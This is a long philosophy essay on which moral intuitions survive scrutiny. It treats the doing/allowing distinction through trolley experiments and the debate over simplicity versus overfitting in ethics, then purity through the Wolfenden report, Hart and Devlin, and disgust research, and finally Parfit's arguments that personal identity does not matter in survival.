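Joshua Greene, Fiery Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, tested whether judgments about the footbridge case also depend on "personal force", which a person exerts when the strength of his own muscles moves the victim. According to the figures Greene later gave in his book *Moral Tribes*, 31% of participants approved of pushing the stranger by hand and 33% approved of pushing him with a pole. When the agent could instead drop him through a trapdoor with a switch, 59% approved if the switch was on the footbridge and 63% if it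 was far away. Personal force therefore affected approval much more than distance or touch did.

But personal force didn't always matter. In another version, the agent has to run along the footbridge to reach a switch and knocks the stranger off on the way. He uses his own muscles, but the stranger's fall does nothing to stop the trolley. In this case, 81% of participants approved. Participants objected most strongly when the agent both used personal force on the stranger and needed his death to save the five.

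Greene thinks that people have an automatic alarm against ordinary violence, and that muscular force has no moral importance of its own. If he is right, people have reason to distrust their verdict on the footbridge case. It doesn't follow that they should distrust the distinction between doing and allowing, because the agent kills someone in all of these cases. The experiments varied how the agent kills, and none of them compared drowning a child with letting her drown.

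### Kagan's demand for a deeper principle

In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Shelly Kagan argues against the distinction without relying on people's reactions to trolley cases. He objects to "dangling distinctions", which people treat as morally relevant although no more general distinction explains why they are. He imagines a slaveholder who wants to know when a gentleman must help someone who is being whipped, and who finds that a principle based on skin colour fits all his intuitions. The slaveholder has found out what his intuitions depend on, but he hasn't justified them. Kagan thinks defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing harm are in the same position, and should therefore count allowing harm as no better than doing it. He argues that we have to accept either that morality always requires the best available results or that it makes no substantive demands at all.

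Zhao replies that many dangling distinctions survive reflection. Most people go on distinguishing between themselves and others, or between friends and strangers, after they notice that nothing deeper supports the difference. They don't feel that a justification is missing, because they never thought one was needed. People also have to weigh a general ban on dangling distinctions against their convictions about particular cases. Most are very sure that someone who drowns an innocent person is a monster, while someone who lets her drown is callous or a coward. It is not obvious that they are, or should be, more sure of Kagan's principle. Kagan also relies on a dangling distinction himself, because he can't derive the difference between producing the most good and producing less from anything more basic. He accepts that justification has to end somewhere, but Zhao asks why it should end with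 one such distinction and not several. Zhao suspects that any answer would already assume that simpler theories are better.

The ban might rest on fairness. If I blame Tom harshly for breaking a promise, I should blame Jane as harshly for breaking one in the same circumstances. But fairness only requires me to treat like cases alike, and people who accept the distinction deny that killing and letting die are alike. The slaveholder example also gives Kagan less support than he needs. The slaveholder profits from his principle, which is a reason to distrust it whether or not something deeper supports it. Whether the distinction between doing and allowing also comes from a bias is a separate question.

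### Curve-fitting with unreliable intuitions

The economist Robin Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, compares moral theorizing to fitting a curve to scattered points. The points are intuitions about particular cases, and the curve is a set of principles. A curve that bends enough can pass through every point, but some of the points are probably in the wrong place. To choose a curve, one has to decide how probable each curve was before considering the points (usually favoring simple curves) and how large the errors in the points are likely to be. The best curve has the highest product of its prior probability and the probability of the observed points if that curve is correct.

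In general, the larger the errors a person expects in her intuitions, the simpler the principle she should prefer, because large errors can look like real exceptions. Two people with the same intuitions can therefore reasonably arrive at different principles. If one thinks her intuitions are rarely wrong, she will keep many exceptions that the other drops.

Hanson considers it a sign of error if an intuition came from accidents of history, or if it serves a person's own interests or her group's without her noticing. He argues that intuitions about health care show both signs, because people evolved to care for the sick partly to show loyalty to their allies. He proposes to fit principles to more trustworthy intuitions, then apply those principles where intuitions are doubtful. He says the result could be as simple as utilitarianism, but need not be.

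Huemer develops a similar method for moral realists. He advises them to look for a large body of intuitions that fit together, to avoid those peculiar to one culture, and to distrust those that favour reproductive success or the person who has them. He compares the realist to a detective who interviews six witnesses separately about a getaway car. Two give the same licence number, and the other four each give a different one. The detective can trust the two, even though most of the witnesses are wrong, because the chance that two of the six would pick the same wrong number at random is about one in 145 million.

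The analogy depends on the witnesses making their errors independently. People with the same evolved psychology may make the same moral error, and in that case agreement among 42 countries is no better evidence than agreement among witnesses who talked to each other first. Huemer knows that biases skew judgments in particular directions, so he screens intuitions for bias as well as for agreement.

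The distinction between doing and allowing does poorly under this screening. A well-off person who rejected it might feel obliged to give away much of her money, so she has a motive to keep it. Huemer also gives the belief that avoiding harm matters more than helping as an example of a mid-level intuition, one that is neither about a single case nor fully general. He thinks such intuitions combine the weaknesses of both kinds, because they are concrete enough for emotion and culture to distort them but general enough that people may accept them after thinking only of typical cases. Self-interest can favor either side, though. Everyone benefits when others are strongly reluctant to harm them, and a poor person would gain if others accepted a strong duty to help. The fact that a belief is convenient for some of the people who hold it also doesn't show that it is false.

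Huemer has more trust in formal principles, such as the principle that if two acts are each wrong, doing both is wrong. He uses this principle to challenge even a weak version of the distinction, on which some ways of harming a person are wrong even if they produce a slightly greater benefit for someone else. Suppose one act costs Ann 1 unit of welfare and gives Ben 2, while another costs Ben 1 and gives Ann 2. Each act on its own may be a forbidden kind of harm. But doing both leaves Ann and Ben each 1 unit better off, and it is hard to believe that this wrongs them.

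Huemer doesn't claim that the argument is decisive, and he mentions several replies. One is that an act stops being a forbidden harm when the other act compensates the victim. This is plausible, since a surgeon who cuts a patient open and then repairs him hasn't wronged him by cutting. But it adds another clause to a distinction that already needed clauses about threats, means and force. With enough clauses, one has to ask whether they describe morality or only fit the errors in people's intuitions.

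### Powers on overfitting

Statisticians call a model overfitted when it has so many adjustable parts that it fits the errors in its data. Powers argues that ethicists run this risk without guarding against it. She treats many moral theories as models that take the plain facts of a case and predict whether an act is right.

Her main example comes from Immanuel Kant. He held that we must never treat any person merely as a means, a principle that makes no mention of sex, yet he defended the husband's authority over his wife. Powers doesn't claim to know how Kant reached this view. But people around him took unequal marriage for granted, and a theorist could make the principle agree with them by adding a clause about the superiority of husbands. Powers finds four faults in such a model:

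- The clause is ad hoc, so the theorist deserves little credit when the model fits.
- With enough clauses she could fit any set of judgments, so a good fit doesn't show that the judgments have anything in common.
- The model will predict badly in new cases. For example, it would also approve of unequal pay and unequal treatment in public life.
- The model can't help her find bad data. If she had left the principle alone, its conflict with the accepted view of marriage would have warned her that the view might be wrong.

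Powers sees the same danger when philosophers revise a principle after every new trolley case. The usual checks don't help them much. Nobody can check by observation whether it was right to turn the trolley, as a forecaster can check a prediction of clouds by looking at the sky. Scientists often test a finished model on data they held back, but Powers doubts that ethicists have enough good data to do this or would know which cases to hold back.

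Powers recommends that philosophers revise their models mainly in response to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. The switch and footbridge cases both come from the rule "harm one to save many". Kamm's tractor cases seem to need a further condition, so a model that gives an odd answer to them may not need fixing. Powers offers no exact test for when a rule is too complicated, and she allows that some strange cases may be important for other reasons.

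She uses simplicity only as a tiebreaker between models that are equal in every other relevant respect. A more complex model might explain more or cover more cases, and she sees no clear way to weigh those advantages against its complexity. But if overfitting is a real danger in ethics, as she argues, simplicity sometimes has to outweigh fit. An overfitted model almost never ties with a simpler one, because its extra clauses make it fit the data better. In Kant's time, the principle with the clause about husbands would have matched more of people's judgments than the principle without it, so a tiebreaker wouldn't have applied. Her advice about cases wouldn't have helped either, since marriage is neither rare nor hard to describe.

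### Zhao's case for simplicity

Zhao offers a reason why simplicity might count in favour of a moral theory. If two students hand in identical essays, a teacher will suspect that they worked together, because identical essays are likely if they did and almost impossible if they didn't. Zhao takes this reasoning from the philosopher of science Elliott Sober and applies it to duties. Suppose it is wrong to injure people, to break promises and to leave kindness unreturned. A pluralist such as Ross holds that each of these acts violates a separate duty. A simpler theory holds that they are all wrong because of one feature they share, such as causing suffering.

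If there are n possible duties and each may or may not hold, pluralism allows 2^n patterns of moral facts. A simpler theory, on which a single feature explains all of these facts, allows only m patterns if there are m candidates for that feature. When m is much smaller than 2^n, the simpler theory gives each of its patterns a much larger share of the probability, so it gains more support if one of them fits.

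But intuitions can be wrong, so the simpler theory doesn't have to fit all of them. Consider an illustration, not taken from Zhao, with 10 possible duties and 20 candidate features. Pluralism and the single-feature theory start out equally probable, and within each theory every pattern is equally probable. Each intuition independently has a 0.2 probability of being wrong.

Pluralism allows 2^10 = 1,024 patterns, so it gives any particular set of ten intuitions a probability of 1/1,024, or about 0.00098. If one of the ten intuitions contradicts the best candidate feature, the set has a probability of about 1/20 × 0.8^9 × 0.2, or 0.00134, under the single-feature theory. This ignores the other 19 features, which would help the single-feature theory a little. Dividing the second probability by the first gives odds of about 1.4 to 1 for the single-feature theory. The table shows how the odds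 change with the number of contradictions and the error rate.

| Chance that an intuition is wrong | No contradictions | One contradiction | Two contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Simple theory, 5.5 to 1 | Simple theory, 1.4 to 1 | Pluralism, 3 to 1 |
| 0.05 | Simple theory, 31 to 1 | Simple theory, 1.6 to 1 | Pluralism, 12 to 1 |

Simplicity therefore gives the theory some support here, but a second contradiction outweighs it. The result also depends on whether the errors are independent. If the two contradicted intuitions always go wrong together, with probability 0.2, the odds again favor the simple theory, by about 1.7 to 1. A utilitarian, who rejects the distinction between doing and allowing harm, contradicts common intuitions about the surgeon, the footbridge and the drowned child. If one bias produces all three intuitions, contradicting them should count for little more than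 a single contradiction, but if each has its own source, the contradictions count separately. Greene's experiments give some reason to treat the footbridge intuition separately from the others, since muscular force has no obvious role in the surgeon's case.

A pluralist could also object to treating all 1,024 patterns as equally probable. If Ross was already confident that promises bind and injuries are wrong before he considered any cases, his theory made the actual intuitions much more likely than 1 in 1,024. But he would have to explain where that confidence came from, if not from the intuitions.

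According to Zhao, whether the argument favours simple theories for a given person depends on how probable she thought such theories were to begin with and how far she trusts her intuitions. He thinks this explains a division among realists. Ross considered the basic duties self-evident and kept nearly all of common-sense morality, whereas Huemer expects widespread bias and is willing to revise a great deal. Those who think moral facts are part of the natural world also tend to expect simple laws, while those who think morality is separate from nature have less reason to.

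### Whether anti-realists may prize simplicity

Zhao's argument relies on counting the ways the moral facts could be. An anti-realist, in his sense, denies that moral claims are true by matching any such facts, so she can't prefer a simple theory on the grounds that it is more likely to match them. Huemer makes a related point about bias. Calling an intuition biased means saying that something led it away from the truth, and he thinks an anti-realist with no independent truth to appeal to can do little more than make her existing attitudes consistent.

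Quasi-realists are anti-realists who hold that moral claims express attitudes but still want to speak of moral truth and probability. Zhao doubts that they can use the calculation. Michael Smith pointed out that disapproval varies only in strength, and its strength seems to show how wrong a person thinks an act is, not how sure she is that it is wrong. Nicholas Makins has proposed that being sure means having unmixed attitudes. Even if that works, Zhao sees no reason why mixed attitudes should obey the laws of probability.

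Zhao has already rejected the moral reason for preferring simple theories, that dangling distinctions are unfair. An anti-realist might instead prefer them for the practical reason that they are easier to use. Zhao objects, first, that ease of use seems the wrong kind of reason for believing that someone may kill one person to save five. Second, it doesn't show how much fit a person should give up for simplicity, so it might justify simplicity only as a tiebreaker. A realist doesn't have this problem, because she can measure both by how probable they make a theory. Third, simple theories are often harder to use. Most people make everyday moral judgments quickly and easily, whereas a utilitarian may have to work out the distant effects of many possible acts.

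The remaining reason for wanting general principles is personal taste. Jonathan Bennett, an anti-realist, said he wanted them because he wished to be whole and to see how his attitudes were connected. Zhao thinks this may excuse a person's own theorizing but gives her no right to impose the results on others. If everyone else in a group wants to go to the park, one member shouldn't insist on a film. It would be worse to use one's own preference for tidy principles to condemn people who don't share it for not killing one person to save five.

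Joe Carlsmith's *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* raises the problem that, if there is no moral truth to find, a person could do whatever seems right in each case and not care whether her principles are overfitted. His answer, in the sequel to that essay, begins with consistency. Many people think that they must save a child drowning nearby even if it ruins an expensive suit, that they may buy such a suit instead of saving a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally. No policy can satisfy all three. An anti-realist who notices this has found out that she was wrong about what kind of agent she could be, though she hasn't learned a moral fact.

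She can also be wrong about what kind of agent she is. Carlsmith imagines someone who is eating pork when he hears about a dog kept for months in a cage too small to turn over in. He is horrified, and then remembers that farmers keep pigs in much the same way. He may find that he cares about the pig too and had never thought about it. Or he may feel nothing for the pig and start to wonder what the difference depends on. If it depends on soft fur, he can ask whether he wants his concern to depend on fur. Someone who only says that his values are complicated can't ask this, because he doesn't know what he would be accepting or rejecting.

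This is a better answer than an appeal to taste. It explains why an anti-realist would look for simple patterns in her intuitions, but not why she should change the intuitions that don't fit. Carlsmith warns against distorting the truth about ourselves to get a shorter description, and if a person's values are complicated, an accurate description of them will be too. He therefore gives her a reason to find out what her distinctions depend on and to drop those she can't endorse, as Zhao also allows, but no reason to drop a distinction merely because it complicates the theory.

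Anti-realists also have a practical reason to prefer simple rules, which Zhao's objections mostly don't address. People who live together need rules that they can teach, remember and hold each other to, and a rule with 25 exceptions is unsuitable for that. But this need for simple rules favours *keeping* the distinction between doing and allowing. "Don't kill" is easy to learn, and others can usually tell whether someone has obeyed it. "Prevent every death you can, unless you could do more good elsewhere" is much harder to follow, even though the theory behind it is simpler.

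An anti-realist who follows Carlsmith's advice probably won't treat all the distinctions in the trolley cases alike. When she learns that her verdict in the footbridge case depends largely on whether the agent uses his muscles or a trapdoor, she may well decide that she doesn't want to judge killings that way. But she will probably go on thinking that drowning a child is worse than letting the child drown, even if she learns that nothing deeper explains why she thinks so. A realist with Huemer's doubts about intuition has more reason to give up that belief, but he still has to show that it comes from a bias, and the trolley experiments haven't shown that.

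## Setting aside purity as a moral value

People who value purity think an act can be wrong because it defiles a person, a body or something holy, even if it harms nobody. On this view, two men who have sex in private may do wrong even if both want to and nobody else ever finds out. Many people who used to believe this have changed their minds, and would say they corrected a mistake. Critics of purity also claim that a bias, disgust, explains why people hold the belief. Opponents of the distinction between doing and allowing harm still lack a similar explanation for why people believe in that distinction.

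### The Wolfenden report

According to UK Parliament's *Wolfenden Report*, a short history of the inquiry, over a thousand men a year were being imprisoned for homosexual acts by 1954. That year the government set up a committee under John Wolfenden to review the law. In September 1957 the committee recommended that sex in private between consenting adult men should stop being a crime. It thought the criminal law should keep public order, protect people from what is offensive or injurious, and guard the vulnerable against exploitation, but that there had to be an area of private morality that was "not the law's business".

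According to History & Policy's *Wolfenden and beyond*, these ideas came from the utilitarians. Bentham had called homosexuality an "imaginary offence", and Mill had argued that the state may interfere with people only to prevent harm to others. But the committee's report still condemned homosexuality as immoral and called for research into treatment, according to an EBSCO reference article. The committee wanted to take purity out of the criminal law but leave it in private morality.

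### Devlin and Hart

The judge Patrick Devlin attacked the committee's principle in a 1959 lecture, later included in his book *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965) and reprinted in the course packet *HUL 360* (Burra, 2018). He argued that shared ideas about how to live hold a society together, so a society may use the law to protect its morality, as it uses the law of treason to protect its government. One man who gets drunk at home every night may hurt nobody else, but a country where half the population did so would be in trouble. Devlin concluded that the law may in principle reach any area of private life, though he wanted as much freedom as society could safely allow.

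He said lawmakers should find the limit by asking what any twelve people picked at random for a jury would agree on after discussion. He accepted that their judgment might be mostly feeling. He thought it would be wrong to ban a practice out of disgust alone, but that deep and genuine disgust was a good sign that a society was reaching the limit of what it could tolerate. The Spectator's *The Crime-Makers* objected that Britain had dozens of moralities and that disgust was a dangerously subjective way to choose between them.

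Devlin defended the law by pointing to a harm, the collapse of a society whose members no longer share a morality, and not by arguing that gay men defile themselves or anyone else. H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher who answered him, called this the moderate thesis. Hart distinguished it from the extreme thesis, which he found in the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, that enforcing morality is good in itself, whether or not society would suffer without it. Someone who cares about purity for its own sake is closer to Stephen than to Devlin.

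Hart asked Devlin for evidence. Devlin had offered little more than a remark that history shows loose morals to be an early stage of decay, which Hart found no more credible than the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality causes earthquakes. Devlin seemed to assume that someone who breaks the rules about sex will probably go on to break those about theft and violence, and Hart knew of nothing to support that. Hart also accused Devlin of equating a society with its current morality, so that any change in the morality would destroy the society by definition. Devlin replied that he had only said immorality *can* threaten a society, as subversion can, and that a change in the rules of a game does not usually make it a different game. This reply avoids the absurd conclusion that any moral change destroys a society, but Devlin still needed to show that this particular practice was dangerous.

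Devlin had a better argument about consent. A man who kills someone at the victim's request is guilty of murder, though he is no danger to anybody who wants to live. Devlin thought the only explanation was that the law enforces a moral principle, the sanctity of life. Hart answered that the law may be protecting people from their own bad decisions, as it does when it restricts the sale of drugs. He likewise argued that a law against cruelty to animals can exist to spare the animals pain. In both cases, he used someone's welfare to explain a rule that had seemed to need a further principle.

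This doesn't work for every rule. In *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Feinberg discusses Stephen's observation that judges punish a more wicked offender more heavily than a less wicked one who did the same damage. Feinberg says even liberals wouldn't want to change this practice, although it can't be justified if the law's only aim is to prevent harm. So people may well care about more than harm when they punish. But a thief's wickedness has nothing to do with defilement, so a person can accept Stephen's point without giving purity any weight.

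### After the law changed

Parliament followed Wolfenden's advice in 1967, for England and Wales only. The new law covered men aged 21 or over and left out the armed forces, and EBSCO's *Wolfenden Report Recommends Decriminalizing Consensual Sex* stresses that it merely exempted some acts from penalties. Still, Devlin had said that this kind of change could endanger a society, and English society did not collapse. *Social Integrity and Private ‘Immorality’* (2001), a paper that partly takes Devlin's side, quotes a community worker in Glasgow who similarly warned that repealing Section 28, a law against promoting homosexuality, "could destroy Scottish society". The Scottish Parliament repealed the law in 2000 without any such result.

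This history is the main reason so many people think it was right to give up sexual purity as a value. The old law sent men to prison, and it also made life miserable for men who obeyed it. Hart pointed out that most people rarely feel an urge to steal or wound, whereas sexual desire is part of daily life and suppressing it can affect a person's whole character. People could also stop condemning gay sex and keep nearly everything else they cared about in sex and relationships. They could still condemn rape, deceit and broken vows, and hold gay couples to the same standards as everyone else.

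A believer who thinks that gay sex offends God will not agree that so little was lost. She never claimed that it would bring down society, so England's survival is no evidence against her. The events after 1967 are strong evidence against Devlin's defence of the old morality, but they don't show that only harmful acts can be wrong. To show that, critics need a reason to distrust the conviction itself, and several have looked for one in psychology.

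### Harmless offences

Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) asked whether people condemn acts they find offensive but harmless. They told stories to 360 adults and children, rich and poor, in Brazil and the United States. In one, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. Students at elite universities mostly treated such acts as matters of convention or personal taste. Most other participants, especially poorer ones, thought the acts were morally wrong. How much an act would bother these participants predicted their judgment better than whether they thought it did harm.

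Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy later studied how people try to justify such judgments. In their best-known story, Julie and Mark, who are sister and brother, decide to have sex once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The researchers interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia. Whenever a student gave a reason for disapproving, such as the risk of a deformed child, the interviewer pointed to the detail in the story that ruled it out. The share who said that what Julie and Mark did was all right rose from 20% to 32%, a change of only about four students. Many of the rest ran out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding. They concluded that the students had judged out of immediate revulsion and looked for reasons afterwards.

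They never formally published the study, though Haidt and Björklund later reported a second one. According to the course notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, they gave half the participants a distracting task to do at the same time. These participants were dumbfounded more often, but they judged the acts no differently and were no harder to persuade. This fits the idea that people need effort to find reasons but not to make a judgment.

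Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had kept their reasons and merely stopped mentioning them. They first asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The claim that Julie and Mark would keep the secret scored 83 on average, but the claim that sex would not damage their relationship scored only 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them scored 20.

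The researchers repeated Haidt's interview with 28 other students. Of these, 21 disapproved of the act, and none of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their minds. The average number of reasons they offered fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong. By Haidt's criteria they were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

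In a third study, Royzman and his colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object. They surveyed 53 students over several weeks and found 14 who believed both that Julie and Mark did no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had disapproved. In interviews, one of them withdrew her disapproval, another decided that harmless acts could be wrong after all, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth, a man, still disapproved but could not explain why. The researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53, or about 2%.

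That figure shows how few students had no reason to object. It is little evidence of how often people without reasons keep objecting, since only three such people were left to interview. The third study also gives defenders of purity some support, because 42% of the students said that breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong even when it harms nobody. But when asked why, about seven in ten of these students appealed to bad consequences for people in general.

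Royzman and colleagues accept that people who think an act is wrong may be quick to assume that it does harm, so some of the students may have believed the relationship was damaged because they already disapproved of the act. If so, they were not dumbfounded, but their belief about harm was not an independent reason for disapproving.

### Whether purity is one value

Haidt later developed moral foundations theory, which holds that people have several innate moral mechanisms, including one for harm and another for purity. According to the theory, the purity mechanism began as a protection against poison and disease and then extended to sex, food and religion. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2022), Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues reviewed how psychologists had used the idea of purity between 1990 and 2019 and found about nine meanings, from respecting God to not eating disgusting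 things. The acts that researchers had counted as impure included incest, selling one's soul, keeping an untidy room and wearing clothes that don't match. Gray and his colleagues think the only thing these acts have in common is that they don't obviously harm another person. They see good evidence that people use the language of purity in moral argument, but none that a separate mechanism produces judgments about purity.

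They think people condemn such acts because they see harm in them. The anthropologist Richard Shweder found, for example, that Brahmins in India thought it wrong for a son to eat chicken soon after his father's death. They spoke of pollution, but they also believed that the meal could stop the father's soul from reaching the afterlife. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) generalize from cases like this, arguing that people everywhere condemn what they see as harm to someone vulnerable, but that people in different cultures see it in different acts.

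In an article published by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, supporters of moral foundations theory complained that if impurity is just harm to the soul, we still have to explain why some people see harm there and others don't. That is a fair complaint about the psychology, but someone deciding whether to give purity up needs to know whether her judgment depends on a belief about harm. If a Brahmin stops believing in the afterlife and then has no objection to the chicken, he has corrected a factual belief and lost nothing he valued for its own sake. If he still objects, purity was one of his values. Asking people what harm they see can't distinguish these cases, because in both he would have mentioned his father's soul at first.

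Some evidence suggests that purity judgments work differently from other moral judgments. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people judge harmful acts much more severely when the acts are larger or more frequent, while their judgments of acts like sacrilege depend much less on the amount. This fits the idea of defilement, since one drop of sewage spoils a glass of water about as thoroughly as ten. But Gray and his colleagues note that the acts psychologists use to study purity also tend to be weird, so it is hard to tell whether people are responding to the impurity or the weirdness.

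The dispute continued in 2023 in comments on a theory by Léo Fitouchi and others that puritan rules exist to support cooperation. In *Puritanism needs purity, and moral psychology needs pluralism*, Graham, Atari and colleagues (2023), including Haidt, agreed that purity has to do with cooperation but denied that all moral thinking therefore comes down to harm or fairness. Kollareth and Russell (2023) took the other side, arguing that none of the three marks psychologists had proposed for a purity violation is unique to purity. The proposed marks were that the violation disgusts people, that it seems to taint the wrongdoer's soul, and that people care less about whether he meant to do it.

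If Gray is right that purity is a loose collection of concerns, nobody can give it up all at once. Someone who stops condemning gay sex still has to decide whether to condemn desecrating graves, and an argument that discredits one judgment may not apply to the other.

### The argument from disgust

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes the best-known case against disgust in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She draws on experiments by Paul Rozin, who found that people refuse a drink after a sterilized cockroach has touched it, even when they know it is safe. Nussbaum thinks disgust expresses a wish not to be an animal that decays and dies. In her view, people project this wish onto others by treating them as dirty in order to feel clean themselves, and she traces how Jews, women, gay men and members of low castes have been treated this way. She argues that indignation, unlike disgust, involves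 more than wanting to keep something away, because an indignant person claims that someone has been wronged and others can check that claim.

Daniel Kelly argues in *Yuck!* (2011) that people's disgust at a practice is no evidence at all that it is wrong. On his account, disgust evolved to protect people from poison and parasites. It became very easy to trigger because missing a parasite could be fatal, while refusing good food only meant missing a meal. It also spreads to things that have merely touched or resemble something disgusting. Human groups later used the same emotion to enforce their customs and keep outsiders at a distance, but it remained just as prone to false alarms.

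The evolutionary origin of disgust isn't enough to justify setting purity aside, just as the evolutionary origin of the desire for pleasure isn't enough to discredit that desire. If Nussbaum and Kelly are right, disgust differs from other evolved feelings in how often it misfires, both in laboratory experiments and in its long history of being directed at the wrong people.

A more serious problem is that the argument discredits a moral judgment only if disgust produced it. In Royzman's third study, students who felt more disgust at Julie and Mark were more likely to disapprove. But the effect of disgust was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for whether students believed the relationship would survive unharmed. The study had 53 students, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Even so, critics of purity can't assume that every judgment about incest or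 sacrilege comes from disgust. Their argument is more convincing about attitudes to gay men, where Devlin took general abhorrence for granted and gave little other support for his view.

Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, defended disgust in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. He thought nobody could give an argument fully adequate to the horror of incest between father and daughter, sex with animals, eating human flesh or mutilating a corpse, but that people should not trust the horror any less because of this. In important cases, he wrote, repugnance expresses a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them.

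Kass can't easily limit what this admission implies. Many white Americans once felt the same horror at marriage between races, and couldn't put their reasons into words either. To tell whether repugnance is wise, we have to look at something besides the repugnance. In the case of the father and daughter, we can find many objections, starting with his power over her. With cloning, we could ask about the risk of deformity, or what a child would suffer from being somebody's copy. Horror is a good reason to start looking for objections, but it adds little to a serious objection once we find one, and if a long search finds none, I think the horror should count for very little.

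### Corpses and sacred places

Kass's example of the corpse is harder for his critics. Suppose a mortuary worker uses the body of a man without family or friends as a footrest, and nobody ever finds out. Almost everyone thinks this is wrong, even though the dead man feels nothing. Someone who believes that only harm matters can say that such behaviour makes the worker callous towards the living, or that people would be anxious if they expected it to happen to them. But this worker need not become callous, and his secret need not make anyone anxious. Even if both happened, they don't seem to be what makes the act wrong. Some philosophers hold that the dead can be harmed because the interests they had in life outlast them. That may be right, but a man who never thought about his corpse has no obvious interest of this kind.

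Purity and respect both explain the judgment easily. If the problem is respect, the worker is treating the person whose body it was with contempt. The two explanations give different answers in other cases, such as medical students cutting up a donated body. They do far more to the body than the worker with his feet up, and if the problem were defilement, the donor's permission should make little difference. But for most people, his permission and the students' purpose make nearly all the difference, as they should if the problem is respect. Respect also explains why many would object if a student took a piece of the body home and ate it, since the donor hadn't agreed to that.

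People who object to the treatment of the flag often give the same kind of reason. When Royzman and colleagues gave that story to 26 American students, the 27% who thought the woman had done wrong mentioned respect for the nation's history and for what the flag stands for. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people who struggle to explain what is wrong with a harmless but offensive act find it easier to explain what is wrong with the person who did it. This fits the case of the mortuary worker, whose behaviour shows what he thinks of the dead even though it doesn't harm them.

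Dignity is a riskier substitute because the word has two meanings. It can mean that nobody may treat a person as if her will didn't matter, or it can mean a standard that she must meet whether or not she wants to. In 1995 France's highest administrative court ruled that dwarf-throwing was an affront to human dignity and upheld a ban on it, against the wishes of Manuel Wackenheim, who earned his living by being thrown. Perhaps the spectacle encouraged contempt for other people of his height, which would be an objection based on harm. Without a reason like that, the court was telling a willing adult that he degraded himself, and opponents of the Wolfenden report could have said the same about gay men.

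Replacing purity with respect for people loses more when the sacred thing is a place. The Anangu, the traditional owners of Uluru in central Australia, asked visitors for decades not to climb the rock, which is sacred to them, and in 2019 the park closed the climb. A tourist who doesn't believe that anything is sacred can still see that she should stay off out of respect for the Anangu. But if she climbed and no one ever knew, she would have to say that she had wronged the Anangu by ignoring their wishes, while they might say that she had wronged the place. Someone who has given up purity can keep the rule against climbing, but her reason for it differs from the one its makers would give.

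## Concern for survival after personal identity is analysed

Most people care about their own future in a way they don't care about anyone else's. A woman who hears that a patient down the corridor will have a painful operation tomorrow feels sorry for him. If a nurse then tells her there was a mix-up and she is the one having it, she is frightened. She would explain the difference by saying that the pain will be hers. The English philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this gives her much less reason for the difference than she thinks. He analysed what being the same person over time consists in, and concluded that it doesn't matter in itself. Unlike the critics of purity, he didn't rely on the psychology of the people who hold the value.

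### Teletransportation and division

Parfit's *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995) describes a machine on Earth that records the exact state of all your cells and destroys your body. A second machine, on Mars, builds a perfect copy out of new matter. The person who wakes up there seems to remember your life and is like you in every way. Some people think you have simply travelled very fast. Others think you are dead and a replica has taken your place. They say that he is not you, however similar he is, just as two white billiard balls are not the same ball.

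Suppose the second group is right, and consider a milder operation in which surgeons replace some of your cells with exact duplicates, all at once. You wake up if they replace none, and a replica wakes up if they replace them all. Somewhere in between, replacing a few more cells would determine whether you lived or died. Nobody could find that point, because the patient always wakes up believing he is you. A sharp boundary would make sense if each person had an indivisible soul that either stayed or left. Parfit thought this might have been true, but saw no good evidence for it.

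Parfit's own view, which he called reductionism, is that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of connected thoughts and experiences. A nation's existence similarly consists in people living together in certain ways on some territory. If surgeons replace half your cells, you can know everything that will happen and still have no answer to whether the patient will be you. Parfit thought this question was only about words, like asking whether an audio system with half its components replaced is still the same system. Some Buddhist texts go further and deny that there are any persons, but Parfit thought that persons exist, as nations do. He had once claimed that reality could be fully described without mentioning people, but in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* he called this claim a mistake.

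Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, uses the case of division, which he took from the philosopher David Wiggins, to argue that identity isn't what matters in survival. People have survived with half their brain destroyed, so you would presumably survive if surgeons destroyed one half of yours and moved the other into a new body. Now suppose they move both halves, into two bodies, and each half supports your memories and character. The two people who wake up can't both be you, because they are two people and you are one, and nothing makes one of them you rather than the other. It seems to follow that you don't survive, but Parfit asks how a "double success" could be a failure, since you would presumably have survived if only one half had been moved.

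One could answer that the two are a single person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit didn't find this absurd. He imagined a student who splits his mind during a maths exam, tries two methods at once, and then reunites it to write up the better one. But after the operation the two might live at opposite ends of the earth, and if they fought a duel, we would have to ask whether three people were fighting.

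Parfit compares the two operations. Your relation to the person with the left half of your brain is the same whether surgeons save the right half or destroy it. If they destroy it, that person is you, and the relation contains everything that matters in survival. So it must also contain everything that matters when they save both halves, although that person is no longer you. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, Parfit (1993) says that identity is a one-to-one relation and that what matters in survival need not be. Regarding division as death would be like thinking that a drug that doubled your remaining years would kill you. The only difference is that after division the extra years run at the same time as the others.

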